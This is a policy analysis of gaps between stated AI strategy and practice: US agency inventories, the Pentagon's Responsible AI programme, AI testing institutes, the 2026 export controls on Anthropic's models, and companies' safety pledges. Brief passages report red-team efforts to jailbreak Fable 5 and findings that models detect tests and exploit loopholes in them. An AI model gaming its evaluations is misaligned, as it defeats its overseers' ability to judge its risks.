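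In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. The office argued that if an official independently checks the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's assessment, the decision rests on that official's review (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). It thought agencies had been too cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that an AI recommendation will still strongly influence the outcome.

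The disagreement is about whether officials actually review each case independently. Under OMB's memorandum, a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. In October, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quoted an IT official at the Agriculture Department who said that cuts had made it untenable to keep a human in the loop when the department uses AI. Where staff are too stretched to review cases, the personnel office's argument fails, because it relies on that review to justify lighter treatment.

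Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late, and filled in most of the missing safeguard entries. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* lists some odd changes. Customs officials relabelled an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard entries they had already completed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although the department gave September 2025 as the date it became operational. ICE also retired a tool that had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. If the deadline prompted the retirement, the rules removed a risky system, but Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool hadn't worked.

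### Registers in Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada set a lower threshold for what their rules cover than the United States does. Since 2024, British central departments have had to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision affecting the public or deals with the public directly. A tool that summarises benefit claims for a caseworker could easily need a record in Britain but not be covered by the American safeguards. However, the British rule requires only disclosure, so a department can comply by publishing a full record of a poorly tested tool.

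Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions ties disclosure to safeguards. It covers systems that assist officials' judgement as well as those that replace it. Before launching one, a department has to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. The score places the system in one of four levels, and the higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside peer review and a human making the final decision. Officials can still slant their answers, but they can't exempt a system just because a person makes the final decision.

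Like the United States, both countries rely on departments to report their own tools. A short register may therefore mean that a department uses little AI or that it has reported little of what it uses.

### What the published record leaves out

Studies of public records can undercount compliance because agencies do some of the work without publishing it. Lawrence and colleagues therefore had to leave more than half of the 45 duties they examined undecided. They also weighted every duty equally, so a late report on cloud computing counts the same as missing guidance for the whole government.

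The records can also omit problems. The Small Business Administration's inventory listed no high-impact AI, but the agency's inspector general found an unlisted pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that he believed was high-impact. Managers disagreed with him, even though the system could flag loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) adds that the agency had not finished its AI strategy, convened its AI governance board, or set up a process for identifying high-impact uses. The inventories also leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. ICE disclosed only in July 2026 that it had been using an AI translation tool in immigration interviews for a year.

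Total numbers of reported AI uses are hard to compare across years. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses, up 105% from 2024, while Brookings puts the rise at 69% because it uses a higher 2024 figure. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began listing research projects it had left out before.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured formal compliance and could not assess whether it was effective. By January 2026, ICE had labelled its facial recognition app Mobile Fortify as high-impact, in line with the rules, but FedScoop reported that agents were already using it while the impact assessment was unfinished. The label therefore did not protect people the app misidentified in the meantime.

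Veterans Affairs has 90 complete entries, meaning that staff filled in nine fields for each system. Some of those systems help doctors read breast exams and colonoscopies. To find out whether patients are safer, researchers would need to know how often the systems miss a tumour, how often doctors catch those misses, and whether either rate changed after the department began following the rules.

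## Why do agencies depart from the strategy?

Counts of missing plans and relabelled systems show how far practice departs from strategy, but not why. The causes are easier to see in a single policy followed over several years. The best-documented example is Responsible AI, the US Defense Department's programme for making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. (Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War.) The department is exempt from listing its AI uses, so most of the evidence comes from auditors, especially a report GAO published on 14 October 2026.

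### Five principles and 64 tasks

In February 2020, during Trump's first term, the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for military AI, requiring it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021 the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, reaffirmed them and set six priorities, called tenets, for putting them into practice. Since then the department has had a Responsible AI Working Council, a standing group of staff from across the department, to work through shared problems.

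The council prepared the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), which turned the tenets into 64 tasks. The plan presented ethics as a way to speed up adoption, on the theory that people adopt a system sooner when they trust it. The new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Hicks had formed from four older bodies, would supply guidance and policy. The department's components, such as the Army, the Navy and the defence intelligence agencies, would carry out the tasks and find the staff and resources themselves.

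One of the first tasks the components finished was naming or hiring someone to lead on Responsible AI. In April 2026, nearly four years after the plan came out, CDAO's records still listed 29 of the plan's 64 tasks as unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. CDAO was also short of staff. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts there, including an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

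The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that officials from four components ran into problems during those months that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Air Force, for example, was building its own AI oversight system and had trouble finding out how other components oversaw AI. The council has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

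On 14 August 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to him. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that redefined "Responsible AI".

### What ten components told the auditors

Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed ten components and asked each about one AI system, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents.

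| Answer | Components, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step on the governance tenet | 10 |
| Had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in guidance | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| Had identified operational risks | 6 (the other 4 had not) |
| Said no requirement for the system matched the tenets | 4 |

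The components had done more to create committees than to build the principles into particular systems. This is consistent with adopting the policy formally without changing daily practice, but some components had practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. The Air Force said that its suppliers' proprietary models gave it too little information about their data and algorithms. Some of the ten systems may also have been too new to have a monitoring plan. GAO warns against generalizing from ten systems to the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and probably had more.

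The survey closed on the day Feinberg moved CDAO and five months before Hegseth's strategy, so neither decision can explain the answers.

### Vague duties, little money and part-time officers

Vagueness is one of those earlier causes. In February 2022 the deputy secretary ordered a founding directive setting out CDAO's powers, due by 1 June that year. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024) found that the directive was still a draft two years after that deadline. CDAO and the department's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about who was responsible for it. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four bodies that CDAO had replaced, and the draft directive and its companion instruction dealt with only six of those documents. A programme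 manager who wanted to know what Responsible AI required would have had trouble finding out whom to ask. Matland's theory predicts uneven results when a duty is vague and few people object to it, and the ten components' answers were uneven.

The council stopped meeting even though everyone on it knew that it was supposed to meet, so vagueness does not explain the lapse. Officials told GAO that they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management, both of which concerned using AI well. So the people who were supposed to carry out an older set of instructions were spending their time on a newer set about AI risk.

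The evidence that a lack of money caused the departures is mixed. The Pentagon's components got 64 tasks and no dedicated funds for them. But the department asked Congress for $435 million for CDAO's work in the 2025 budget year, by far the largest request of its kind, according to Wang and colleagues. Salaries for ten oversight posts would have been a tiny share of that amount, so the Pentagon could apparently afford the posts but gave them a low priority. However, the department may not have received the full amount, and GAO notes that it said in 2024 that it needed more funds to define its AI workforce.

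Most other agencies had far less. Wang and colleagues found that 65% of 266 federal agencies requested no funds specifically for AI in their 2025 budget documents. Of the 94 that mentioned AI, 34 either included it in general technology spending or gave no amount, so fewer than a quarter of all agencies asked for an identifiable sum. Outside the Pentagon, the average request for a chief AI officer's operation was $270,000, and the few agencies that requested staff asked for between one and nine people. These figures probably overstate the neglect, because agencies can pay for AI oversight from their ordinary technology budgets and began preparing most of these requests before OMB issued its final rules in March 2024.

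Of the 80 chief AI officers whom agencies had publicly named by October 2024, 71 (89%) also held another senior post, most often chief information officer. Only the Justice Department brought in someone from outside government, a computer science professor. In interviews with Wang and colleagues, some officers said that giving the role to an existing official was practical, because an insider knows the agency's systems and can meet a short deadline, and a small agency may not have enough AI work for a full-time post. Officers at larger agencies said that enquiries from Congress, auditors and the press alone could strain someone with two jobs.

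The Pentagon case is evidence that a dedicated office is not enough to keep an agency to its strategy. CDAO was set up to work on data and AI, yet its Responsible AI programme fell behind. But CDAO had to both spread AI through the department and make sure people used it responsibly, so its staff could work full time on the first task and neglect the second.

### Rank and the right to interpret the rules

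The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called Feinberg's decision "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led CDAO's predecessor, said the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority, whatever the intent. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, disagreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the move had made AI more prominent and that CDAO worked faster because it no longer had to maintain its own business office.

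The dates suggest that low rank was not the original cause. CDAO still reported directly to the deputy secretary when the founding directive ran two years late and the council stopped meeting, and the council started again in the same month as the demotion. Rank may matter more for what has happened since. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office restructured after the move. Mapes was talking about how quickly the office could get AI to soldiers, and he could be right about that even if oversight has suffered.

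Other staffing pressures came at the same time. On 28 February 2025, Hegseth froze civilian hiring except in cases he personally approved, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. DefenseScoop reported that many of CDAO's senior leaders and technical staff left. The office also abolished its technology directorate to save money. The freeze would have made any civilian vacancy harder to fill, but the reason officials gave GAO was the restructuring.

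The components also had wide discretion to decide what the rules meant for them. Under a 2023 departmental strategy, they were to carry it out according to their own assessment of how mature they were. Four of the ten in GAO's survey then reported that no requirement for their system matched the tenets. Those systems may have posed few ethical problems, or nobody may have tried to translate a word such as "traceable" into an engineering specification. Civilian agencies use similar discretion when they decide that a system is not high-impact, but they have to publish a summary of the decision.

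### When the goal changes

Some practices that depart from the 2022 plan may now be consistent with the strategy, because the strategy itself has changed. In the January 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026) told its staff that moving too slowly carried more risk than "imperfect alignment". Under the heading on Responsible AI, the department ruled out models with "ideological tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in a speech that month that responsible AI now meant "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws". He added that the days of "equitable AI" were gone. "Equitable" is one of the five principles that the department adopted under Trump in 2020, when it meant taking steps to reduce unintended bias. Because Trump's second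 administration reversed a principle adopted under his first, a change of party cannot fully explain the reversal.

The memo's list of "blockers" to be eliminated does not mention responsible AI or ethics, although Defense One (2026) read the memo as including them. The list does include testing and certification, on which any safety policy depends. A new monthly board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The ethical principles and the 64 tasks come from departmental memoranda and plans, so the board could apparently waive them.

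Nobody has formally cancelled the 2022 plan, however. CDAO was still tracking the plan's 64 tasks three months after the new strategy came out, and the department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to address the staff shortage. Officials therefore have to satisfy both a plan in which ethics is a route to speed and a later memo in which slowness is the greater danger. The memo sets deadlines and requires monthly reports to the deputy secretary, so most officials would attend to it first.

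The memo suggests that the department knows how to make its components act when it wants to. Each of seven "pace-setting projects" has a single leader and must produce a first demonstration within six months. Components had 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data, and anyone who refuses CDAO's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. The memo sets dates and measures for speed, use and "model objectivity", but none for safety. It is too early to say that the method has achieved much, because the one project that Federal News Network described as already launched in May 2026, a website that gives staff access to commercial AI models, was running before the memo.

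### The agencies' own explanations

CDAO and administrative officials said the founding directive was late because it needed so much coordination across the department and because too few people were available to publish policies. That resembles Pressman and Wildavsky's account of Oakland, where the need for many separate agreements caused delay without much open opposition. CDAO also disputed part of the inspector general's criticism, arguing that the secretary's office had given it all the authority it needed by approving the overall AI strategy, and that uneven results came from the department's silos. The inspector general declined to adopt that explanation because the evaluation had gathered no evidence for it.

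Civilian agencies gave similar reasons in 2024. Of the 42 that filed a full compliance plan, 28 identified barriers to using AI responsibly, most often involving money, expertise, computing infrastructure, data and unclear rules. The Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement. The Treasury complained that federal definitions of AI kept changing. Veterans Affairs reported similar problems to GAO, along with difficulty complying with federal AI policies.

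Agencies have a reason to give these explanations, since a shortage of money reflects better on them than a lack of effort. OMB also asked agencies in its template to describe barriers, so some may have listed a few just to fill in the form. Still, the complaints about unclear rules are specific enough to check, and GAO's 2023 finding that OMB had not yet written its guidance gives them some support.

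Another explanation is that agencies do not always turn instructions into duties for their own staff. OMB instructed agencies to share what they had learned from buying AI. In 2026 GAO reported that four of them, including the Pentagon and Homeland Security, were not prepared to do so because their own policies did not require them to collect such lessons.

### Why so many more agencies complied in 2024

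In 2024, 86% of the largest agencies published the plan that OMB required, compared with 12% for an earlier plan in 2022. Money was still short and most AI officers were still part-time, so something else must explain the increase.

The earlier rules also set deadlines, but agencies missed them. The difference in 2024 was that OMB issued its own guidance before it expected anything from agencies. Every agency then had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish a plan, counted from the same date. Under the 2019 order, OMB's guidance came more than a year late, and nobody told agencies whether they were covered.

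OMB also gave agencies a template, which Wang and colleagues reconstructed from phrases that recurred across the plans. All the plans covered its main headings, 35 of the 42 reproduced its subheadings, and 11 repeated its language in greater detail. A template makes a plan much quicker to write, and it lets an agency produce one without much thought. OMB also told agencies to post AI documents at a standard web address, and AI.gov collected many of them. Part of the rise may therefore reflect documents being easier to find, since gaps in the public record had left researchers in 2022 unable to judge whether agencies had met many of the duties they checked.

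Naming a responsible officer helped less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues' figures can be used to compare the 24 major departments and agencies with 11 other large independent agencies.

| By 20 October 2024 | 24 major departments and agencies | 11 other large agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Had publicly named a chief AI officer | 24 | 9 |
| Had published a plan, or a statement that they used no AI, by the deadline | 19 | 3 |
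| Had published one at all | 24 | 6 |

At least three of the 11 had an officer and still published nothing. Both groups had the same deadline, template and duty to name an officer, so those cannot explain the difference between them. The White House has more leverage over the major departments, whose heads mostly sit in the president's cabinet, and it followed their progress closely enough to announce that no deadline had been missed. The major departments also have more staff to write plans, so the comparison supports White House attention as an explanation but does not prove it.

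The later duties may have been easier, but that alone is a poor explanation for the rise in compliance from 12% to 86%. The plan that agencies failed to publish before 2022 required them to review their legal powers to regulate private companies' use of AI, which takes lawyers and may alarm industry. The 2024 plan mostly described an agency's internal arrangements, and an agency that used no AI could say so in a short statement, as 13 did. But the earlier duty could be easy too. The Department of Energy met it by writing "None" throughout, yet most agencies published nothing.

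The 2025 plans are further evidence that compliance depends on attention from the top. Trump's OMB kept the chief AI officers and set another 180-day deadline for a similar plan, which agencies now had practice writing. Yet FedScoop could find no plan from nine of the largest agencies, all of which had published one within weeks of the 2024 deadline. The government shutdown explains some of the delay, but the task had not become much harder, and the White House was by then mainly pressing agencies to adopt AI faster.

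If that reading is right, an agency's compliance depends heavily on whether someone powerful is checking, and officials will concentrate on whatever that person can see. Wang and colleagues found something similar in their interviews with chief AI officers. They warned that short reporting deadlines and a narrow focus on risk rules could encourage "compliance theater", in which officials satisfy the formal requirements but neglect the leadership the role was meant to provide. They also noted that the chief AI officers had their own council, while the staff who did most of the work had no equivalent. The Pentagon did have such a forum for Responsible AI, but it was not convened for most of a year.

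## Do the government's AI testing bodies and budgets follow its stated priorities?

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced a public body to test the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Neither body can force a company to hand over a model or delay a launch. When the US government decided in June 2026 that foreigners should not have access to two new models, it used the Commerce Department's export control powers rather than the testing body housed in that department.

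### The British and American testing bodies

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce to which ministers had committed £100 million in 2023. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute examines some models before their public release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) names it among the testers who tried to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The testers, who also included US officials, private firms and Anthropic's own teams, spent thousands of hours on the work. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

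The institute has no legal right to this access, and the US government can interrupt it. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5. As written, the order covered the British testers who had just examined the model. In October Conner said outsiders did not know whether America's unpublished framework for early access stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the institute may not see the strongest American models until they are on sale.

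The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, far less than Britain's £100 million, although most of the leading developers are American. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented it as industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, with a focus on national security.

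The June 2026 order gave CAISI no role of its own. The NSA decides which models the order covers, and officials need only consult Commerce, through NIST's director. The consultation requirement was added after a May draft, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the draft and the signed order by the lobbying firm BGR. The other notable change cut the government's early access period from up to 90 days to up to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14.

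The NSA is a reasonable choice to run a classified test of models' hacking skill, but the order sets up no similar test for biological weapons or for AI systems that escape human control, two of the dangers that Bengio and colleagues examine in their international report. They also found that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers with full access to a model can therefore still miss a dangerous ability.

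Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the Trump administration had done "no preparatory work" for reviewing models and had hired no experts, PYMNTS reported. Khan has a political reason to be critical, and Anthropic says US officials tested Fable before its launch, which suggests they had done some preparation.

### What the public money pays for

In 2021 a US national commission proposed a civilian AI research budget of $8 billion in 2024, doubling each year to $32 billion in 2026, and a Senate working group later endorsed the $32 billion figure. Funding earmarked for safety has been much smaller. In 2023, for example, the National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems, and Open Philanthropy, a private funder, paid part of it.

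These figures give a sense of scale, but they can't be used to calculate a percentage. The billions were targets, and research on making AI reliable or explainable is often labeled as something else. Federal records are also too incomplete to give the total. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025), a study of federal grant notices, found that grant summaries and spending data miss some grants that involve AI.

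The June 2026 order made defence against AI-assisted hacking a priority but provided no new money for it. Trump gave OMB 30 days to find out whether existing grant programmes had funds to spare for people developing AI that detects software flaws.

### Nine of 407

People have begun to cite a statistic from Bateyko and Levy's study as a measure of how little the US government cares about AI safety when it awards funding. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how AI policy forms, briefly repeats the figure that nine of 407 AI-related federal funding opportunities contained explicit guardrails, but the original finding is narrower than this suggests.

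Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 notices from civilian agencies inviting grant applications between 2009 and 2024. They searched these for 13 terms such as "machine learning", read the 633 matches, and discarded those in which AI was incidental. Of the 407 that remained, 298 funded AI work directly, through research, new tools, training or business partnerships. The other 109 suggested using AI for another goal, such as predicting which tenants were at risk of eviction. Only nine of the 407, about 2%, set conditions specifically on AI.

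Those conditions required applicants to disclose how they would use AI, or discouraged or banned its use. One of the nine notices, from the Library of Congress, barred grant winners from using generative AI to produce teaching materials. A State Department grant for research on the danger that AI could help people design harmful chemicals would not qualify for its topic alone, because paying for safety research is not a condition on using AI. The figure therefore does not mean that safety receives 2% of the money.

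The count also leaves out many of the most relevant funders. Bateyko and Levy excluded the defence and intelligence agencies. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, which fund a great deal of basic research, are missing because they probably publish their notices elsewhere, so the $20 million safety programme could not have appeared. The count also starts in 2009, long before any federal AI safety policy, so the 2% may understate what agencies do now. Several of the nine notices date from 2024.

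In this case the agencies were not disobeying the strategy, because the strategy itself did not require safeguards for grants. Biden's OMB required safeguards when agencies used risky AI themselves but expressly exempted grants, even though advocacy groups had asked it to include them. The same administration knew how to attach risk controls to grants, since it did so in its biosecurity policy. Trump's replacement memorandum also leaves grants out.

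The omission matters because agencies can rarely add conditions once a grant has begun. In 2023 the Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for security cameras in public housing, and some local officials used them for facial recognition and to gather evidence for evictions. Members of Congress demanded that the department intervene, but it replied that nobody had broken a rule. It later banned automated surveillance in future grants. Bateyko and Levy found 25 notices in similarly sensitive areas, including policing, education and health care.

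### Eighteen days of export controls

With Anthropic, the government imposed more control than its strategy called for.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an order setting up voluntary early access and disclaiming compulsory licensing |
| 12 June | Commerce bars all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | Commerce clears Mythos 5 for a small group of users; OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 |
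| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finishes the voluntary framework but does not publish it |

Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday and contained no specific details of the national security concern. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, so the ban applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. To ensure compliance, the company disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ban as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

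Anthropic believed someone had shown officials how to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. It warned that no developer could launch a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

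This account comes from a company defending its product, and outsiders cannot check it because officials gave their evidence only verbally. Anthropic also conceded that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. An official could take that as a reason to keep a model with strong hacking abilities off the market, however good its safeguards.

Commerce began easing the controls two weeks later, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026).

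### Does this amount to licensing?

Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in his Lawfare article. He had made the argument in August for the Center for American Progress, where he is vice president for technology policy. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the administration now acts as a licensing authority because it determines what standards a new model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. The GPT-5.6 launch is important to his case because Commerce had issued no order to OpenAI. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it had planned an open launch and was holding back at the government's request. Conner thinks OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

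Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that launch. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, whereas the risk consultancy RANE (2026) said the federal government had vetted them. OpenAI added that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

Analysts had disagreed about the order from the start. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, took it as evidence that the administration still had little appetite for regulation. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, predicted the opposite. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme was really compulsory preapproval. By the end of June, events looked much more like the second prediction, but they do not prove that the order caused them, since Commerce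 used a separate power.

The administration's formal position, set out in the June order, is still that early access is voluntary. It presented the action against Anthropic as a matter of national security. A Commerce spokesman said the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports him as saying that officials had worked with the company to analyse and approve the model, which is hard to reconcile with a process that requires no approval.

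The word "licence" is accurate for Anthropic. In the letter ending the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce wrote that "a license is no longer required" to export the two models. The requirement lasted 18 days and legally applied only to foreigners, but in practice it made the models unavailable to everyone. The case is weaker for OpenAI because it rests on an inference about why the company agreed. If a developer released a covered model without showing it to the government first and faced no consequences, that would show that the nominally voluntary framework is also voluntary in practice.

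Publishing the framework would help too. Tech Policy Press argued that officials could disclose which capabilities trigger a review and still keep the tests secret, much as chip export rules use public measures such as processor speed. Conner worries that under secret rules a president could give one political party's committee early access to a model and refuse the other's, though he does not claim this has happened. He and Anthropic accept that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but they want Congress to set the procedure. Conner would add a time limit, mandatory disclosure and court review.

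### Why Commerce could act

On 12 June neither the classified test nor the voluntary framework existed, and officials had until 1 August to produce them. The new order gave Commerce only a right to be consulted, but export law let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Congress had already granted that power, so Commerce avoided the legal obstacle that Just Security saw to a licence requirement based on the June order alone. It is less clear whether the power properly covers an AI model that customers use over the internet, but Anthropic complied the same day.

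The White House may have changed its mind after the president signed the order, in which case Commerce was not acting against his wishes. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Even if the White House did change its mind, the administration could use only the powers its departments already held. If it had only had CAISI, it could have asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, but Anthropic could have refused, as firms can now refuse such a request from Britain's institute.

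Agencies do not always use the powers they hold. Grant-making agencies could have attached conditions on AI to all 407 notices but did so in nine. The commerce secretary was paying attention to hacking by AI in June 2026, while the housing department dealt with facial recognition only after reporters had found the cameras.

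## How far have AI companies kept their safety promises, and what explains the gaps?

The Commerce Department could stop Anthropic's models in June 2026 because Congress had already given it the power. Governments have no such power over most of what they want from AI developers, so they have asked for promises instead. Companies made one set of promises to the Biden White House in 2023 and another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Outsiders could verify compliance with only about half of the 2023 promises. By mid-2026, several leading firms had weakened the most demanding part of their safety frameworks, the pledge to pause.

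### Eight promises to the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies agreed to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous abilities, and to let outsiders do the same. They also agreed to share information about risks and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. The remaining commitments were to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

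In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

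The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's results section also gives an average of 22.9% for this commitment, but the individual scores it lists average 17%.

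| What the company promised | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the dangers the White House listed | 2 |
| Give its trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
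| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them market the models. They all got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but the researchers could not confirm that members told each other about risks there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 access agreements with the institute.

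### What the 53% measures

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but a company can keep a promise without publishing anything. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish. A company that protects its weights very well has good reason not to describe how, so some of the zeros on weight security may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. However, at least one company met each of the three questions on weight security, so others could probably say more without helping thieves.

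Some scores are probably too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scoring was also inconsistent for commitments that didn't apply to a company. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, largely because companies that made no such models got full marks. But several companies that largely did not develop models scored zero for protecting model weights. This inconsistency has little effect on the overall average, which would fall only to about 50% without these two commitments, but it makes the ranking of the eight commitments less reliable.

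The study also cannot establish that the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with less than 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean they had less to change. Bigger companies also have more staff to write public documents.

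In 2024, MIT Technology Review used a different method: it asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws. The two studies largely agree, but both depend on what companies chose to tell the public.

### From Seoul to the weakened pledges

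In Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to write safety frameworks. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assessed nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked seven outside experts to grade them on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Had published a framework |
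|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

Four of the nine companies had no framework, but only those that signed in Seoul had promised one. Any signatory that still had none two years later had failed to do the main thing it promised. The index gives companies some credit for signing, though one reviewer thought signing meant little.

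The reviewers' most serious criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all published safety frameworks, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit. Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

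Companies were also unclear about who could stop a launch. OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a launch without the executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

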